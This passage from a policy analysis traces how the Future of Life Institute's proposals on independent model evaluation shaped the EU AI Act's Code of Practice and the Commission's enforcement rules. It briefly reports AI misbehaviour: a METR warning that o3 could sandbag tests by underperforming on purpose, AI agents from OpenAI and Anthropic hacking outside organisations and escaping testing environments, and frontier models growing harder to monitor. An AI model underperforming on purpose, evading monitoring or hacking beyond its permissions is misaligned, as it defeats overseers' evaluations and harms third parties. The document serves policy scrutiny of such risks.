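It is less certain that outsiders find what insiders miss. The nonprofit Partnership on AI argued in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that independent assessment brings in broader expertise and makes people more willing to trust the results. The argument is strongest for weapons risks, where a government evaluator may have secret information that the company lacks. But insiders usually know the model better and have more time with it, so an outside team with 20 business days and limited access could easily find less.

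The survey can't settle this because it recorded only what experts expected, and Uuk and colleagues called for empirical evidence on whether the measures work. In a 2023 paper, FLI cited aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 under heavy regulation, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of outside inspection from other causes of the decline. The argument about trust needs less evidence, because an outside test that finds nothing new can still give the public a reason to believe the company's result.

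Providers' most practical objection was that there were too few evaluators. In response, the drafters added the exemption for providers whose search for an evaluator failed in the second draft, and the grace period in the third. Others wanted to increase the supply. The *Position Statement* from the think tank interface proposed that the AI Office accredit evaluators and that the EU and its member states support the market with competitions, grants and funding. It cited an estimate that AI assurance as a whole would be worth 276 billion US dollars a year by 2030, but that figure doesn't indicate how many teams can test a model for bioweapons risk.

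Three weeks after the Code came out, Santeri Koivula of FLI and Alejandro Tlaie addressed the funding problem in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025). They compared the situation with that of steam boilers in nineteenth-century Germany. In 1865 a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person, and more than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies now best known for checking cars. Koivula and Tlaie published the article under their own names, so it is not necessarily FLI's position.

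The comparison supports the idea that an inspection industry can grow from almost nothing once someone pays for it. It is less helpful on method, because boiler inspectors know what a fault looks like, while AI evaluators are still working out what to look for. A mandatory rule would create demand for evaluators, which is a good argument against waiting for the market to mature. Without any exemption, though, the rule would have blocked new models whenever the qualified evaluators were busy, so some version of the search exemption was hard to avoid. The exemption's weakness is that the provider both runs the search and judges who is qualified.

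Industry lobbyists objected that the AI Act does not require outside testing. Article 55 requires evaluation without specifying who does it, and Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing" only as appropriate. The lobbyists asked the drafters to make external assessment optional, with the Code only encouraging it when a model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them and a qualified assessor was available. The second draft had treated added risk and missing expertise as alternatives, but the lobbyists' proposal required both. Few leading developers would admit to lacking the expertise, so the clause would rarely have applied.

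As the lobbyists said, the Act doesn't require every company to use outside testing, but a voluntary code can still include it, particularly since the recital lists it as one way to evaluate a model. A company that prefers another method can decline to sign and show that its own approach is adequate.

Providers also feared that outside assessment would be onerous and become a system of approval before release. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* responded that the report to the AI Office was not due until release and that providers were free to disagree with their assessors. A 20-day call followed by 20 days of testing takes eight weeks, although a provider can run the call while still training the model. Brakel and Uuk had argued that the largest developers could afford to comply, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged the need for independent audits before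 launch.

The security objection is harder to dismiss. An evaluator with access to a helpful-only model, or to a model's inner workings, could leak something dangerous or commercially valuable. The lobbyists wanted flexibility over methods instead of an emphasis on this kind of deep access. The final Code lets providers take security measures and requires evaluators to protect confidential information. These precautions are sensible, but a reluctant provider could use them to avoid outside evaluation. If no evaluator accepts its terms, the provider can report that it found nobody qualified. The drafters explicitly accepted this outcome in their notes to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office would then have to judge whether the terms were reasonable.

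### What FLI got

FLI largely got what it requested in the German register. The Code requires providers to have qualified, independent outsiders test a model before release, unless the model is comparable in safety to an established one or the provider fails to find evaluators. But the third draft had contained a similar duty for more than three months when FLI declared its request in June 2025, so FLI may have been defending the clause as much as asking for something new. The attempt to make the clause optional failed. FLI's contribution is unknown, and other participants had strongly urged the drafters to make testing mandatory since the first draft.

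FLI got much less of what it had wanted in 2023. The Code does not require a certificate from an accredited auditor, let any evaluator hold up a release, or require an outside review of the provider's testing procedure. It lists peer review only as one way to show that results are reproducible. But the AI Office receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation and can ask for more, so it can check a provider's interpretation of its test results. Those checks require skilled staff, and the chairs and vice-chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

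## How FLI judged the final Code and what it has asked for since

On 10 July 2025, a few hours before the Commission released the Code, Caroli and FLI's Risto Uuk defended it in an opinion piece, *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025). They called the text "substantially weakened from previous versions" but still urged the Commission to apply the rules on time.

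The article is the most direct known judgment of the Code by anyone at FLI, but it gives only the views of its two authors, one of whom, Laura Caroli, did not work for FLI. She was a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and had spent ten years advising Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament.

The article names no provision that had become weaker. Its evidence consists of warnings from EU lawmakers and a civil society coalition, which show that others were worried but not what had changed. The drafts partly support the claim that the Code had weakened. Discrimination was no longer on the list of required risks, and outsiders now only ran tests instead of assessing the risk as a whole. But the final text required more of providers on fundamental rights than the third draft had.

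Caroli and Uuk argued mainly against delay. A week earlier, 46 chief executives of European companies had asked for a two-year pause in the Act's rules for GPAI models and for high-risk AI systems, products used in sensitive areas such as hiring. In another letter, 33 startup founders and investors called the Code "incomplete" and complained that companies could not comply with unfinished rules. Caroli and Uuk replied that the duties come from the Act, not the Code, and that companies had been able to read them since mid-2024.

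The Code was weaker than its drafts, but critics of that weakening could consistently want it applied on time. A pause would have suspended the legal duties themselves, so anyone who wanted strict rules had good reason to prefer a weakened Code to a two-year gap. The concessions also helped the case against delay, because the drafters had just spent two months trying to accommodate industry, which made it harder for companies to call the result unworkable.

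Caroli and Uuk also argued in the article that the rules were feasible, since many leading developers had already published safety frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched best practice. But if that is right, the Code required little that the more careful companies weren't already doing. Its main benefit would then be that a regulator could check whether companies kept promises they had previously been free to drop.

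The EU granted about half of the industry letter's requests. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause, and the GPAI rules applied from August 2025 as planned. But a later package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

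Uuk was more neutral about the finished text in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, which FLI publishes. The summary line of the 21 July 2025 issue describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help industry comply. By mid-September the newsletter was relaying concerns about whether OpenAI's GPT-5 met the Act's requirements.

### Other judgements of the final text

Partnership on AI, which had commented on several drafts, was happier with the result. It found most of its recommendations in the Code and welcomed the wider range of risks, including those to fundamental rights. But it still wanted the next version to say more about both of FLI's main subjects, with more guidance on identifying systemic risks and more detail on external evaluation before and after release. It also asked for a safe harbour for evaluators, which would protect people who test models in good faith from legal retaliation.

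Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired the Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the Code as a compromise and a "first level of protection" but worried about its implementation, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. Their position is close to Caroli and Uuk's but hardly independent of it, since Caroli worked in Benifei's office for a decade.

Think tanks looked further ahead. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) considered it "of the utmost importance" that companies adhere to the Code, and wanted to start discussing amendments. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) valued the Code mostly as an example for other governments. It praised the drafting as transparent and inclusive, which was generous because some workshops were open only to providers. It also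 reported the complaints about privileged access and suggested that the AI Office and the drafters publish a report on questions such as which meetings should be open.

### Who signed

The Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. It included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral, according to MLex's *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025). Mistral signed the Code less than a month after its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had signed the request for a two-year pause.

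By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta was still not on the list, nor were large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Chatham House reported that Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, had argued that the Code's "over-reach" would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe. Google shared some of this worry but signed.

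The number of signatories, 28, is a poor measure of support for the safety rules because many are small firms whose models are unlikely to fall under the Safety and Security chapter. It matters more that most of the leading US developers accepted the chapter and Meta did not.

### FLI's advice on enforcement

FLI next turned to the Commission's regulatory powers. On 12 March 2026 the Commission published a draft regulation on how it would evaluate models and run proceedings that could end in a fine, and it took comments until 9 April, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

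FLI's response was *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). Unlike the July 2025 article, this paper represents the institute's position. It doesn't mention the Code.

FLI welcomed the draft's broad rights of access, which let the Commission ask for a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and for every level of access that the provider's own staff have. FLI argued that tests through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, can miss systemic risks. It cited a warning from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that its tests of OpenAI's o3 were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without the testers noticing.

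FLI also supported a power to make providers switch off any logs of the Commission's tests, since a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model to them. And it backed interim measures, which allow the Commission to keep a model off the market in an emergency before fully establishing an infringement.

The first and longest of FLI's seven recommendations concerned the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint to run evaluations. The draft told the Commission to take into account an expert's contracts with providers over the previous 12 months. It did not mention research funding, access to computing power or seats on advisory boards, and it did not make experts declare their interests. FLI contrasted this with the European Medicines Agency, which restricts experts who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years. It proposed the following periods:

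- During the appointment: no current ties to any GPAI provider. The rule would also cover the current interests of close family members.
- Past ties, until 2 August 2028: no restrictions, so that people can move straight from AI companies into evaluation.
- Past ties, after 2 August 2028: a conflict of interest involving any GPAI provider in the 12 months before appointment would exclude the expert automatically. For the period between 36 and 12 months before appointment, the Commission would consider only ties to the provider whose model is under evaluation, and these would not necessarily disqualify the expert.
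- After the appointment: no job or other ties with GPAI providers for 12 months. This would apply from the start, including before August 2028.
- Declarations: public, and covering current interests and those of the past three years.

Until August 2028, FLI's proposal would have been looser than the Commission's draft in one respect. An engineer could have left OpenAI one week and evaluated its newest model the next, whereas the draft had the Commission take the old job into account. FLI proposed this because of the shortage of evaluators, which had also worried the Code's drafters. The 12-month ban on going back would remove an obvious incentive to please a former employer. But it might also put off the engineers FLI hoped to attract, because they would have to stay out of the industry for a year afterwards.

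FLI also wanted the Commission to help build an evaluation profession through training, funding and a public register of evaluators.

The other recommendations included longer evaluations, access to models without their safeguards, and publication of the findings. These and the rules on independence address weak points in the Code. It leaves the status of paid evaluators unclear, treats 20 business days as enough for most tests, and does not guarantee access to a helpful-only model. Partnership on AI had also found that the Code gave too little detail about when providers should release summaries of their safety reports.

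However, the draft regulation covered only evaluations by the Commission and its appointed experts. Even if the Commission had accepted everything FLI asked for, the rules for providers that hire their own evaluators under the Code would not have changed.

### What the Commission adopted

The Commission adopted the final rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July 2026. FLI came closest to getting what it wanted on the independence of experts. Experts must now declare their interests, and the Commission may end an appointment if serious doubts arise about an expert's independence. It must consider contracts over "at least" the previous 12 months, so it can look back further. But FLI had wanted termination to be compulsory, and the final text does not ban experts from joining a provider for 12 months afterwards.

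FLI had less success with its other six recommendations:

| What FLI recommended | FLI's reason | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures also after proceedings open, and expressly for models already on the market | Investigations of complex models take time | Only before proceedings open; no express mention of models already on the market |
| Confidentiality for companies that complain about a provider | The provider could cut off their access to the model | No specific protection |
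| Grounds, procedure and maximum amounts for periodic penalties, which add up until a provider complies | One-off fines may not end a continuing breach | Mentions such penalties but sets none of these |
| Published summaries of findings, and a way for civil society and researchers to submit evidence | The public cannot otherwise judge how the Commission enforces the Act | Neither |
| Evaluations long enough for the model's complexity and risk | Evaluators find that thoroughness depends on time | No rule on length |
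| Access to the model with and without its safeguards | Safeguards can hide dangerous capabilities | Not expressly required, though the broad access rights probably allow it |

It is unclear how far FLI's comments influenced the changes. The Commission had its own precedent to follow, since experts on the Act's scientific panel already had to declare their interests, as FLI had pointed out.

Providers also did fairly well. They get at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft, and may object to the experts appointed to test their models. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had asked the Commission to limit access to what an evaluation needs, according to PPC Land. The final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" but still lets the Commission demand everything employees can see.

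### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI models began on 2 August 2026, and the new regulation entered into force eight days later. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, the rules become enforceable only in August 2027.

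*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

Xinhua's summary of the Commission's announcement offers a small clue about how the Commission will interpret the rules on risk. It lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, though these are not one of the Code's four specified risks. The Commission would probably not have mentioned them if it meant to limit the duties to risks unique to frontier models. But this is a news agency's summary, and it omits CBRN weapons, which are one of the four.

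The first test came from incidents at the AI companies. Stan reported that a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, shortly before the powers began.

By mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a company's testing environment, because the Act's duties fall on providers that place models on the EU market, and a model still under test may not have been placed on the market. The incidents also show a limit of FLI's demand for outside evaluation before release, since an evaluation shortly before release could come too late to prevent harm during a company's own tests.

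In November the Commission asked the two companies for more details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions, which Maximilian Henning of the news site Rapporteur had reported. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission can request information before it opens formal proceedings, so these questions need not lead to a fine.

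Three other organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wanted the Commission to go further. In an open letter to EU leaders, described in the same newsletter, they called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers report about themselves, including their evaluation results. FLI is not among the several supporters of the letter listed in the newsletter.

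FLI's own request that month was narrower. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) concerns finished AI systems, not the models covered by the Code. In it, FLI asks for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information. In April, it had asked for similar protection for companies that complain about a model provider.
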